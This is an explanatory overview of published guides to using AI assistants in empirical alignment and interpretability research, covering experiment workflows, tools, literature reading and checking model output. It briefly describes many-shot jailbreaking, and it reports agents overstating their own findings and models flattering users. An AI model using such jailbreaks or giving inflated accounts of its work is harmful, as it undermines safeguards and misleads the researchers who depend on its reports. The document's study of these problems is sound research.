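# Guides to using AI assistants in alignment and interpretability research

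## What the guides are about and the terms they use

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Much of it consists of experiments in which researchers prompt a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude), retrain it or study its internal workings, and record what it does. Since 2024 language models have become good enough to help with these experiments, and some researchers have published advice on how to get usable experiment code from them, how to search the literature with them, and when to distrust their output.

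The first of the main guides is *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (February 2024) by Ethan Perez, who works at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Early in 2025, he and John Hughes, an independent researcher, published a follow-up about tools, *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, most of which Hughes wrote. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had by then supervised more than twenty papers, began a series in April 2025 with *How I Think About My Research Process*. Mark Bissell, Michael Byun and Daniel Balsam wrote *You and Your Research Agent* (2 October 2025) for Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability. Clément Dumas, who studies what changes inside a model when developers train it further, published the instruction file he gives his coding assistant, Claude Opus 4.5, and the assistant wrote a companion post, *Collaborating with Humans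 on Research Code*. The most recent guide, *Tips on Leveraging AI for Empirical Research* (2026), draws mainly on work with a later model, Opus 4.8.

Most of these guides are posts on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked discussion sites where much of the field publishes informally. Groups that teach AI safety also use or write material of this kind. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group, lists other pieces by Perez and Nanda among its course readings, and BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, has published its own advice in *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*. (Vibe-coding means having a model write code that you don't read closely.) The guides are based on experience, not controlled comparisons. Nanda calls the April 2025 post "massively flavoured by my own subjective experience", and the 2026 tips came mostly from trial and error. Each guide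 describes what worked for one person or team with the models available at the time, so its date matters a great deal in judging whether the advice still applies.

Some readers now give the advice to the models themselves. One commenter on *How I Think About My Research Process* wrote that they condense posts of this kind into standing instructions for their coding assistant, and planned to do the same for their organisation's automated safety researcher. They had not yet tested whether this helped.

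Several of the guides grew out of MATS, a programme in which mentors train small groups of new alignment researchers, called "scholars". Nanda's group is full-time and runs twice a year, according to *About Neel Nanda*. Hughes was a MATS mentee under Perez in the summer of 2023 and wrote a guide with newcomers in mind, which Nanda forwarded to mentees. Perez describes the usual arrangement as a weekly meeting, with written updates on most days in between. The typical reader is therefore a capable beginner who works without a supervisor present for most of the week. An assistant is most useful during those hours, but its mistakes are also least likely to be noticed by someone experienced.

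### A day of empirical research

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model praises an essay more warmly when the user claims to have written it. Such a difference would be a case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise the person it is talking to. The researcher needs a few hundred essays and two versions of the request, with and without the claim of authorship. A script sends every combination to the model and stores the replies. Then somebody has to read the replies, or find a way to score them, and decide what to do next. The effect might appear only for bad essays, or the scores might be so noisy that the researcher first needs a better scoring method.

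Perez recommends a daily cycle for this work. An experiment runs overnight, and in the morning the researcher reads the results, picks the next experiment, writes the code for it and starts it. Perez excludes interpretability from this advice. In a comment on the follow-up by Hughes and Perez, Nanda pointed out that interpretability researchers often wait only minutes, or even seconds, between experiments.

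An assistant can help at every step of the loop. It can write the essays and the script, start the run on a rented machine, grade the replies, and suggest what to try next. Goodfire's researchers were surprised by how good the suggestions for follow-up experiments were. In the essay example, language models are then both the thing being studied and the tool for measuring it. If the grading model has the same bias toward flattery as the model it grades, the scores may hide the effect.

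### Four stages

Nanda divides a research project into four stages. This division is useful because an assistant's help and errors have different consequences in each stage.

Ideation means choosing a problem. It can take weeks of reading, or no time if a mentor supplies a question. Next comes exploration, which aims to gain information. The researcher may have only a broad question, such as "what changes in a language model during chat training?", and should run many quick experiments, plot the data in different ways and follow up oddities. Nanda thinks beginners often get stuck here because they believe they should already have a hypothesis and a plan, and feel bad that they don't.

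The understanding stage starts once the researcher can write down a hypothesis and has some idea of what evidence would count against it. Nanda's example is whether a chat model stores a summary of the user's request at the special marker that ends the user's turn. The aim is to convince oneself one way or the other, and the best experiments are those whose results would differ sharply between rival explanations. In distillation, the last stage, the researcher reduces the findings to a few claims and makes a case strong enough to convince a sceptical outsider. This is harder than convincing oneself, because the outsider has not seen all the small pieces of evidence along the way. Researchers often find while writing that an experiment is missing and go back a stage or two, which Nanda regards as normal.

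The April 2025 post does not cover coding. The AI tool it recommends for literature reviews, during ideation, is Deep Research, a mode in which a model searches the web at length and writes a report. Nanda also credits Gemini 2.5 Pro as co-author of the post, which is an example of help with distillation. Researchers use experiment code in the two middle stages, and most of the later guides concentrate on them. Mistakes are more serious in later stages. A bug during exploration may waste an afternoon on a false lead, while the same bug during distillation goes into a paper.

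### The technical vocabulary

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to understand a model through its internals, meaning its weights and activations. The weights are numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every input, while the activations are numbers the model computes for each piece of text. A language model reads text as a row of tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of these computed numbers, which is also called an activation. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still practise on, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token at each layer. Researchers can treat each list as a point, *h*, in a 768-dimensional space. Much of interpretability involves looking for directions in that space that correspond to something a person would recognise.

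A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that predicts one property from an activation *h*. To look for truth, for example, a researcher records activations for a set of true statements and a set of false ones, then fits a list of weights *w* and an offset *b* so that *w*·*h* + *b* is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. If the probe also correctly sorts statements that were not in the fitting data, the information is present in the activation. A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses that information.

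A **steering vector** is a direction that the researcher adds to the activations while the model is running, so that the activations *h* become *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the vector and *α* sets its strength. If the output changes in the expected way, that is causal evidence, which a probe does not give. Steering can also be used on image models. Goodfire had an agent take the difference between an image model's activations for smiling and frowning faces and inject it into new images.

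A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

The dictionary usually holds many more directions *d* than there are numbers in *h*, but training pushes nearly all the coefficients *f* to zero on any one input. Each direction together with its coefficient is called a "feature", and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the inputs that make the coefficient large. In Evo 2, a model of genomes, one feature is active on stretches that contain ribosomal RNA. SAEs are less highly regarded than they once were. On the *80,000 Hours* podcast, Nanda told Robert Wiblin about cases where plain probes did better than fancier techniques, and Wiblin's summary describes SAEs as the field's biggest bet, which fell short of early expectations.

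A **notebook**, usually made in Jupyter, is a document consisting of blocks of code, called cells, that the user runs one at a time, with each result appearing underneath. Whatever a cell loads stays in memory, so a researcher can spend several minutes loading a large model once and then try twenty small variations on it. An ordinary script would load the model again on every run. But cells can run in any order, so a result on the screen may depend on a variable that the user has since changed or deleted. Hughes and Perez call notebooks "notorious for bugs" for this reason.

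An exercise that Nanda sets for beginners uses most of this vocabulary. The task is to build a "happiness" vector for a small model such as GPT-2 Small:

1. Ask a larger language model, by way of a program, to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones.
2. Run all 64 through the small model and record the activations at a middle layer.
3. Average the happy activations, average the sad ones, and subtract: *v* = mean(*h* happy) − mean(*h* sad). Whatever the two sets have in common, such as being English sentences, largely cancels out.
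4. Add *v* to the activations at that layer while the small model continues some ordinary prompts.
5. Have the larger model rate how happy the continuations are, with and without the vector.

If the ratings go up, the vector works. The code fits in a short notebook, and a current assistant can write all of it from this description.

### Chat window, editor, agent

The guides assume three different kinds of tool, and they differ in how much of the work passes in front of the user.

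In a chat window (ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in a browser), the user types a question, reads the answer and copies out anything worth keeping. This was the usual way to use a model when Perez wrote in February 2024. That guide mostly treats the model as the thing to study, and says that a single message to GPT-4 from a phone may be enough to show whether an idea is worth an experiment. The use of models as helpers was still rather modest. For example, one of Perez's fellows replied to the post with flashcards that GPT-4 had made from it, with small corrections by hand.

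The second kind is a code editor with a built-in model. The guides most often name Cursor, a modified version of VS Code. The user can highlight lines and ask for a rewrite, which appears directly in the file, or ask questions about the project in a side panel. By early 2025 Hughes and Perez considered such tools essential to their projects, and Nanda agreed in the comments that they were "basically mandatory".

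A coding agent edits files, runs the code, reads the error messages and tries again, over many steps, while the user does something else. Hughes and Perez tried an early one, Devin, which cost $500 a month. It got stuck on a formatting check because it had the wrong version of Python, but they called it "one to watch". The guides' view of agents changed in the second half of 2025. In September Nanda still steered learners towards the editor and kept agents for throwaway code and first drafts, but a month later Goodfire reported several months of interpretability experiments with agents, including a version that ran without supervision. Dumas, introducing the post that Claude wrote, described feeling like a senior researcher with a very talented, sometimes opinionated assistant, and almost always let it act without asking permission. *Tips on Leveraging AI for Empirical Research*, from 2026,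 describes a good day in which the researcher briefs an agent on an idea, the agent runs the whole experiment on a rented machine, and the researcher comes back to a report. It adds that later models may call for different habits.

Someone using a chat window sees every line, someone using an editor sees the changes, and someone using an agent may see only a summary. This difference matters more when mistakes are hard to notice, as they often are in research.

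### Code that runs and is wrong

Software developers check their work with unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code on an input whose correct output is known. An agent fixing a bug can keep trying until the tests pass. Goodfire observes that research has "no such verifiable reward". A researcher can test parts of the setup, such as whether the vector goes in at the intended layer, but nobody can write a test for the conclusion, because the experiment is meant to find it.

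A small flaw in the prompts or the code could spoil the happiness vector experiment. Suppose a language model writes the happy prompts and ends nearly all of them in exclamation marks. Then *v* is partly a vector for exclamation marks, the steered text fills up with them, and the model that rates the text scores it as happier. Or suppose the code reads each activation at the last position in the row, and the shorter prompts end in padding, filler tokens that bring every prompt to the same length. Some of the averages then describe filler. Neither flaw need produce an error message, and the final chart may still slope upwards. Adding a random vector of the same length as a control, or reading the prompts and the steered texts, would catch the problem. Nanda asks researchers to be this suspicious throughout the understanding stage, by considering alternative explanations, using strong baselines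 and searching for bugs, and warns that this takes constant effort.

Ordinary programming mistakes can stay hidden in the same way. Claude gives an example from Dumas's project, a toolkit for comparing models. A collaborator was puzzled that code which should have crashed had worked in July. The program had a bug in how it stepped through batches of data, but the bug had never caused a crash because somebody had accidentally deleted the function that would have exposed it.

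Agents make the problem more pressing because they produce results faster than people can check them and, in Goodfire's experience, tend to be optimistic about their own findings. Dumas, writing later about Opus 4.6, found that it could work for hours on a vague research task and return with an almost good report. But it did too little to challenge its own conclusions, and reviewing its work took longer than expected. In Perez's overnight cycle, researchers do that review in the morning, and any mistakes they miss affect what runs the next night.

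## Ethan Perez and John Hughes on fast experiments, 2024 and 2025

The overnight cycle is part of a larger argument for speed. Perez opened *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (February 2024) with a list of what strong collaborators do and gave each item a rough weight. "Getting ideas to work quickly" gets 70%. Driving the project's direction gets 20%, split evenly between day-to-day choices and the broader question of what to study. Clear communication gets 5%, and the last 5% covers things like being a good teammate.

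Of the 70%, 45% is for implementation speed, which is more than twice the weight given to direction. Perez's example of doing it well is a collaborator who discusses an idea with him one day and tells him the next day whether it worked. A weekly one-hour meeting should feel too short to cover all the results. Quick code is better than tidy code until the mess starts to slow the project down. People who are going slowly should notice it and ask for help without embarrassment. The other 25% is for getting things to work at all, which includes diagnosing failures and choosing next steps that the supervisor would have endorsed.

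Perez limits these weights to experimental work on language models and says they shift with a person's role. He usually gives people on their first project the research question, so execution counts for more. He thinks most people can get good at the skills on this list with 6 to 18 months of practice, and says he was slow at implementation himself half a year into research. The percentages are one supervisor's impression of the people he has worked with, and he offers no data on whether those who score well produce better research.

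### Why speed matters so much

Perez takes the reason from Jacob Steinhardt's *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), an essay on projects that succeed only if several uncertain things all go right. Steinhardt recommends starting with the task that gives the most information per unit of time, which can be estimated from either the time a researcher can expect to save or the rate at which a task fails.

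Suppose a researcher wants to train a model to stop flattering people. This works only if the model already flatters people and the training stops it. Checking for flattery takes half an hour of chatting, with, say, a 50% chance that it is there. Testing the training takes a 16-hour run with a 70% chance of success. If the researcher chats first, they have a 50% chance of not needing the run, which saves 0.5 × 16 = 8 hours on average. Doing the run first saves an average of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 hours of chatting, or nine minutes.

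The second method assumes that failures occur at a constant rate *λ*. A task of length *T* then succeeds with probability *p* = e^(−*λT*), so *λ* = −ln(*p*)/*T*. The failure rate is about 1.39 per hour for the chat and about 0.02 per hour for the training run. The researcher should start with the task with the higher rate, because a failure there would probably show up sooner.

With language models, the first test can be very quick. Perez thinks that carefully choosing the quickest test yields at least ten times more information per unit of time. He has no measurement for this, but a gap that large is easy to believe when one test takes minutes and the other takes a night.

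He also argues that many ideas sound reasonable and it is unclear which will work, so the fifth or the twentieth on the list may be the first to succeed. If each idea independently had a 10% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 41% after five attempts and 88% after twenty.

A commenter on *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* agreed about the volume of experiments but doubted that Steinhardt's reasoning applies to deep learning. The commenter argued that in that field it is hard to show that an abstract idea is false, and that failing to make one version work teaches little that generalises. This objection seems right about failures. If a model does badly with one prompt, another prompt or some training might still bring the behaviour out. A quick success is much more informative, since it can show on the first afternoon that the idea is possible.

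### The order of attempts

Perez's workflow is for projects that try to get a model to do something, such as write test questions or attack another model. He asks researchers to follow a fixed order of steps when trying an idea, and to skip a step only for a very strong reason. One such idea is that a language model could write good test questions for sycophancy.

The first step is to type the request into a chat window 10 to 100 times, using several different models. The researcher reads the answers and improves the prompt after each batch of mistakes by stating exactly what the questions should look like, giving background, and warning against recurring errors. This needs no code or data. After an afternoon of it, the researcher may find that the questions are already good enough.

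If they are not, the researcher writes between one and ten example answers by hand and pastes them into the prompt. Practitioners call this few-shot prompting. It takes about an extra hour of careful writing, and the examples often show a standard that is hard to put into instructions.

The third step replaces the handful of examples with as many as the prompt will hold, taken from an existing set of labelled data. This still involves no training, but somebody now has to find the data and write a script to assemble the prompts, and each request costs more because the prompts are longer.

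The next method is best-of-*N* sampling, in which a script requests *N* answers to the same prompt, a second model scores them, and the script keeps the highest-scoring one. Perez calls an *N* of 8 all right and 100 great. If the answers are independent draws, the best one falls on average at the *N*/(*N* + 1) point in the distribution of the model's answers, which is the 89th percentile for 8 and the 99th for 100. Sampling costs *N* times as much and the researcher needs a reliable scorer, but there are few settings to adjust.

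The scores used to judge answers can be misleading. One common scorer is a preference model, which developers train to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because it only learns to compare answers to the same request, a single score means little alone. Perez suggests also scoring a standard reply, such as a refusal to help, and comparing the two. If the answer scores *s* and the refusal scores *r*, the estimated probability that people prefer the answer is e^*s* / (e^*s* + e^*r*). He also warns that a chat model's raw probabilities may not be calibrated, although its top choice is meaningful.

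Supervised fine-tuning comes fifth, and changes the model's weights by training it on examples of the wanted output. The researcher now has to choose a learning rate, a batch size and the number of passes through the data, then wait for a run to finish to judge those choices. Perez gives a quick check for questions with two possible answers. Pure guessing gives a loss (the penalty for putting low probability on the right answer) of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69, so a model whose loss on unseen questions stays above that is doing worse than guessing. He also recommends watching accuracy alongside loss, since one can improve while the other gets worse.

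Reinforcement learning is the last step. Over many rounds, the model produces answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This combines the scorer from the fourth step with the training from the fifth, and it takes more computing time and more complicated code. Perez, citing OpenAI's WebGPT work, says best-of-*N* often matches reinforcement learning, and he recommends trying it first. The highest-scoring samples show what reinforcement learning would push the model towards, so a researcher can spot a faulty scorer before starting the training.

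Perez also recommends that any experiment a researcher runs often finish within about 16 hours, to fit the overnight cycle. To shorten experiments, he suggests smaller models, shorter prompts and fewer test questions. He considers 1,000 questions "pretty safe" and 300 the minimum for a clean trend. For a score near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 2.9 with 300. Either number is enough to detect a large effect, but a difference of two or three points between methods could easily be noise.

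In all of this, the researcher tries the idea on the language model or uses the model as a component of the experiment, such as the scorer. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* contains no advice on having a model write the code. Perez mentions coding as a task on which the model under study may make mistakes, and he describes productive hours as basically time spent coding and running experiments. The 45% for implementation speed was a judgement of how fast a person could program.

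### The toolkit of January 2025

Eleven months later, Hughes and Perez added advice about tools. They start from the 70% figure and argue that getting ideas to work quickly depends partly on knowing which tools exist. Many of the tools they list are unrelated to language models, such as tmux, which keeps programs running on a remote machine after the researcher disconnects, and uv, a faster way to install Python packages. They recommend Cursor most strongly and advise paying $20 a month for the Pro version, because the free one limits calls to the best models. They consider it better value than any other tool on the list. A project can also include a rules file that tells Cursor's model how to behave, an early form of the standing instructions that later guides discuss at length.

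The agent Devin could take on a small task in the background and submit the change for review. Perez and Hughes thought research automation would probably look like this one day, but they had reservations about Devin itself. At $500 a month, they considered it worth buying only for a team to share or for researchers who wanted to demonstrate misaligned behaviour in an agent.

The list also includes AI tools for smaller jobs. Perplexity answers questions from the web with citations, and exa.ai searches by meaning instead of exact words, which helps with literature reviews. Otter and ReadAI transcribe meetings, and Granola expands rough notes into full ones. Other programs turn a code repository into one long prompt, so that a researcher can ask a model how unfamiliar code works. Hughes and Perez also recommend paying for ChatGPT or Claude, because they think people who study language models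 should talk to the best ones constantly to know what they can do.

### De-risk mode and extended project mode

The January 2025 post divides research into two modes. In de-risk mode, the researcher tries to answer the most important question with as little overhead as possible, working in a notebook, copying old notebooks freely and skipping documentation and thorough code review. Hughes and Perez say that Perez spends 75% of his working time this way. He tested the idea of many-shot jailbreaking in about 50 lines of notebook code. This attack applies the third step of his 2024 order by filling a prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests until the real model does the same.

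Extended project mode begins when the idea has survived and the work involves several people or a lot of computing. Team members move the code from notebooks into organised scripts, write tests, and review each other's changes in pieces small enough to read properly. Moving the code often exposes bugs that are hard to see in notebooks, and a bug at this stage can mean rerunning days or weeks of experiments. Runs should be easy to stop and resume, so every model reply is saved as it arrives. Each experiment gets its own dated folder so that somebody can reproduce a number if a reviewer asks about it months later.

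Hughes and Perez treat the choice between modes as a matter of timing, because too much engineering early on wastes effort on ideas that will be dropped, while too little later puts the whole paper at risk. Before starting any experiment, they ask what result they expect, whether learning it would be useful, and whether they are changing too many things at once.

Errors can go unnoticed in de-risk mode, and a commenter lists several in a long comment under the post. One is to use the first few hundred items of a dataset as a test sample. Some datasets, such as Alpaca, are not in random order, so the sample may cover only one type of question. Another is to send a chat model text without the formatting its developers trained it on. The program may still run despite either mistake. The commenter mainly guards against such errors by printing and plotting a lot and looking into anything odd.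 The commenter also summarizes Perez's ordering, which puts prompting first, then supervised training, then reinforcement learning.

Nanda passed the post to mentees but noted that interpretability experiments involve shorter waits, and that almost an entire project may stay in de-risk mode, so researchers need a notebook much more than overnight queues. Nanda thought much of the other advice still applied, including the importance of working fast. When asked for more tools, Nanda described using a speech-to-text app to dictate rough descriptions of experiments to Claude and Cursor, then watching them happen. This was in early 2025, and it is close to how people use agents now.

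### What later tools have overtaken

Cursor, which Hughes and Perez strongly recommended, has since been renamed. SpaceX bought the company in 2026, and Cursor said in the announcement that it had moved from completing the next few lines of code to building "AI teammates". In late November, Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported that it had become Grok Build but kept its agent harness, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. According to Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, the new version runs agents in parallel, and verification is becoming the biggest bottleneck. The line-by-line rewriting that made Cursor attractive in January 2025 is now a minor use of such a product.

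Researchers have also moved to other tools. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (2026), by a fellow who attended the programme from January to March 2026, describes using Claude Code, an agent that works in the terminal, for all coding. MATS paid for the subscription, which cost $200 a month, ten times the price of Cursor. Meanwhile, agents became cheaper to try. Devin's *Self-serve plans* now lists a free tier and an individual plan at $20 a month, with daily and weekly limits on use, so the $500 price is no longer an objection.

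AI assistants have also weakened the case for notebooks. The same MATS fellow found Claude very bad at working in notebooks but very good at making web pages, so the fellow had it write a script that produces interactive charts to open in a browser. The fellow sees little reason to keep a notebook if nobody is going to review the plotting code every time. This seems fair for experiments that send requests to a model over the internet, but less so for interpretability, where it helps to keep a large model loaded in the notebook.

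Some of the advice on computing has dated too. Hughes and Perez rented graphics processors (GPUs) from RunPod. The MATS fellow, who used RunPod for nearly the whole programme, now says newcomers should start with Modal, which runs a function on a rented GPU without the user having to set up a server. The fellow also questions running experiments overnight, since 32 GPUs running for 30 minutes use the same 16 GPU-hours as two running for 8 hours, and finish 7.5 hours sooner. This only works for experiments that can be split up, and for people with funding. MATS budgeted $1,000 per fellow per week at the time, and the fellow and a teammate asked for $3,000 more.

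Perez told researchers to begin supervised fine-tuning with OpenAI's service, because its default settings are good, and to switch to open models if necessary. But OpenAI closed that service in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Newcomers therefore have to begin with open models or another company's service.

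The advice on what order to try methods in has held up much better than the advice on products. Reinforcement learning is still the most expensive of these methods, and a few of the MATS fellows who relied on it spent $40,000 or more each in three months. The fellow's own team spent about five of its twelve weeks on small de-risking experiments before committing to a project.

The weights are harder to defend. A large part of the 45% rewarded the ability to turn a well-defined idea into working code overnight, and an agent can now do much of that for anyone. Willison (2026) quotes the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos on putting research questions to Claude Code: "a first answer comes back basically for free, in terms of human effort". Papailiopoulos used to put something together clumsily or ask a student for a quick test. This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish how much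 time agents save overall, but the task he describes is exactly the one on which Perez used to judge newcomers.

Steinhardt's rule still applies once the time estimates are updated. A researcher who works with Opus 4.8 reports in *Tips on Leveraging AI for Empirical Research* that reviewing the agent's work now takes up the most time. The task length *T* in the formula should therefore include the time spent checking the answer, and an experiment that an agent finishes in ten minutes may still be slow if its code takes a day to understand. The researcher asks for a single file that reproduces the main result and is short enough to read from top to bottom, and checks exploratory work only for major blunders. They verify a result fully once other work depends on it, which is roughly when Hughes and Perez would have stopped working in a notebook.

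## Neel Nanda on reading, criticism and writing with language models

Hughes and Perez mostly chose tools for running experiments. Nanda's advice of September 2025, written for people entering interpretability, also covers finding and reading papers, getting criticism, and writing up. He assumes that language models struggle to beat experts but often beat novices, so they help most with material a newcomer doesn't yet know. He had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 Thinking in mind, and expected this part of the advice to go out of date fast. Newer models have since replaced all three, but they still have, to some degree, the weaknesses that most of his techniques address.

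### Reading with the source in context

A model answering from memory may have little information about an obscure paper, so Nanda tells readers to put the paper into the context by uploading the PDF or pasting in its full text. The text doesn't need tidying, because models cope well with broken formatting. Readers can also add a code library's source files, which matters in interpretability because the libraries are small and change often. TransformerLens, which many beginners use, had a third version in testing when Nanda wrote, and a model trained only on the second could easily suggest commands that no longer worked. Nanda also shared a folder of ready-made context files for such questions.

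Nanda also uses models as search engines. A researcher can supply a paper they like and ask for related work, or describe a planned project and ask for everything relevant. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda suggested listing the papers one has reviewed and asking what is missing. A keyword search can't do this because the searcher must already know the keyword. Nanda thinks newcomers now have much less excuse for accidentally repeating published work.

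It is harder to say how thorough these searches are. *AstaBench* (Bragg, 2026) gave 57 research agents the same realistic search tools and concluded that AI was still "far from solving" research assistance, despite progress on some parts of it. Those agents predate the models of late 2026. A user who doesn't know the field also can't tell from the answer whether papers are missing. Searching again from a different starting paper gives some idea, since many new titles in the second list would mean that the first was far from complete.

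Even a perfect summary will repeat a paper's mistakes. Nanda warns that many papers are misleading or false, and is sure that at least one of the papers he co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially wrong. He recommends spending minimal effort on most papers, for which a model's summary and a few questions are enough. For the few that a project depends on, he advises reading every word, with the chat open for questions, and working out the paper's motivation and context.

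When accuracy matters, Nanda suggests asking the model to support its answer with quotations, then checking that they are real and make sense. Checking a quotation takes much less time than checking a claim, because a reader can search the PDF for the exact words in a few seconds. The search catches invented quotations, but the reader has to read the surrounding paragraph to notice when a real quotation doesn't support the point. The method also misses anything the model left out, such as a limitation stated in an appendix. By September 2025, Nanda often skipped the check because the best reasoning models had become "pretty good". That seems reasonable when deciding whether to read a paper, but riskier when citing one.

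Nanda thinks people are too passive with models. They read a model's summary of a paper and feel that they have understood it, but it is hard to tell from reading alone whether they have. He prefers to summarise the paper to the model in his own words, by typing or dictating, and ask what he got wrong. This gives the model definite statements to compare with the text. Someone who has confused a probe with a steering vector, for example, will probably say something false about one of them, but could read a correct summary without noticing the confusion. For beginners, Nanda turns this into an exercise in which they put a review of interpretability methods in the model's context, describe each core method to it, and repeat until they get everything right. He also has models set quizzes and coding exercises, although in coding tutorials he wants learners to use the model only as a tutor.

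### When two models agree

Nanda puts important questions to several of the best models, then gives all the answers to one of them and asks it to weigh their strengths and merge them. He says this generally produces a moderately better answer. He also thinks a point that the original answers share is probably not a hallucination (a false statement that a model makes up).

How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 100 factual questions and get 10 wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only one question. Checking the 18 questions where they differ would then catch nine of the first model's ten errors, and about 1.2% of the answers they agree on (1 of 82) would be false. If the second model instead repeats 60% of the first one's errors, they differ on only eight questions, and checking those would catch four of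 the ten. About 6.5% of the answers they agree on (6 of 92) would then be false, compared with 10% of each model's answers overall.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how alike the mistakes of more than 350 models are. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among three wrong options would give a third. This figure differs from the 60% in the example because it leaves out questions that the second model gets right. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and picks the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it repeats 30% of the first model's errors, which leaves three shared errors in 100. More worryingly, the larger and more accurate models, which Nanda tells people to compare, had highly correlated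 errors even when different companies had built them.

The 10% error rate was realistic until recently. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI changed the hallucination rates in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra. The post first gave a rate of 12.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a few hours later gave 9.4%, while Astra's rate fell from 4.2% to 2%. OpenAI said the changes were fixes meant to give its best estimate of performance. If the error rate is 2% and the second model repeats 60% of the first's errors, the two models share an error on 1.2% of questions. A second opinion still removes the same fraction of errors, but there are fewer to remove, so it is worth the trouble less often.

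Models are most likely to share an error when it has the same cause. Two models that read the same overconfident abstract will both repeat its claim, so their agreement isn't evidence that the claim is true. They will rarely invent the same citation, because there are so many possible titles and authors. Nanda also recommends the comparison mode in Google's AI Studio, which can show two answers from the same model side by side. This is useful for getting a better explanation but not for checking facts, since anything the model learned wrongly is likely to appear in both answers.

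A stronger check is to give the first model's answer to a second model and ask it to find the flaws. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the second model should ideally come from a different provider, and that it may find too many flaws, which he considers the right problem to have. Goodfire uses a related method when critic agents review experiments. Suppose the critic flags six of the ten false answers and also 18 of the 90 true ones. The researcher then has to check 24 answers to find six errors, whereas comparing answers found four errors among eight disagreements. The critic is the better choice when an error would have serious consequences, as in a paper's account of earlier work, and comparing answers is enough for everyday reading.

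### Presenting one's own work as a stranger's

Models tend to hold back when they criticise the user's own work, so Nanda suggests making criticism the agreeable response. A researcher who wants feedback on an explanation can tell the model that somebody else wrote it and that it seems a bit off, then ask for help pointing out what the person missed. Or the researcher can say that a friend has asked for brutal honesty and will be offended by anything less. The harshest prompt Nanda mentioned to 80,000 Hours begins "Some moron wrote this thing, and I find this really annoying". He warned that the results can hurt. Feedback on one of his blog posts had sections called "Slight Smugness" and "Air of Arrogance".

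In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested the bias behind this trick. They asked several assistants to comment on arguments, poems and maths solutions, and varied only what the user said about the text. The comments were more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. This supports Nanda's reasoning, but it also shows that the stranger framing replaces one bias with the opposite one, because a model told that a text is bad will be biased towards agreeing.

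Later work suggests a less hostile way to get some of the benefit. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models gave in to a wrong counterargument more often when it came as the user's next message than when they saw both positions together and had to judge between them. Casually worded objections also swayed them more than formal critiques, and "seems pretty off to me" is that sort of objection. So a researcher who wants a verdict on a disputed point should probably open a new conversation and present the two positions side by side, without saying which is their own.

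The hostile framing is still useful because praise given under it is stronger evidence that a draft is good. Suppose, using invented rates, that half of all drafts are good and that a model asked kindly praises 95% of good drafts and 85% of bad ones. Its praise raises the chance that a draft is good from 50% to only 53%. If the model, asked harshly, praises 30% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones, its praise raises the chance to 75%. Its criticism lowers the chance only to 44%, since it criticises most good drafts too. The faults it lists are therefore useful as things to check, but its overall negative tone is weak evidence that the draft is bad.

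Nanda is more doubtful about using the technique on one's own hypotheses. He tells researchers who think they have found something to set a five-minute timer and list the ways it could be false. They can also ask a model to attack the argument, but he says this probably won't work. This may be because the model lacks the information it needs. When it corrects a summary of a paper, the right answer is in the context. The flaw in a hypothesis is often a missing control or a bug in code the model hasn't seen, and rewording the prompt won't provide that information.

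At its worst, sycophancy has convinced people that they made a major discovery, and two LessWrong posts from 2025 were written for them. In July, Justis Mills published *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, for people who believed that their assistant had become conscious or had worked out something profound with them. In September, the user eggsyntax published *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*. Because far more people have been fooled this way than have made real breakthroughs, eggsyntax argues that even someone who feels certain should check. The post suggests first asking a strong model for a critical assessment in a fresh conversation, without the weeks of earlier messages in which the assistant agreed with the user. Only an idea that survives this check is worth turning into a hypothesis that an experiment could disprove.

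### Whether models can judge research

All of this assumes that a model, asked in the right way, can tell good research from bad. In *LLMs for Alignment Research: a safety priority?* (April 2024), Abram Demski, who works on the theory of intelligent agents, reported that models helped him a good deal with programming but gave him little of value when he discussed technical safety ideas with them. He worried that models could speed up AI development more than safety research and leave safety behind. Models have improved enormously since then, but they did poorly in the first direct tests of their judgement about safety research.

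In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two safety research proposals. They took 93 proposals by people in Anthropic's fellowship programme, had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have led to them, and had it write 135 new proposals answering 45 such questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

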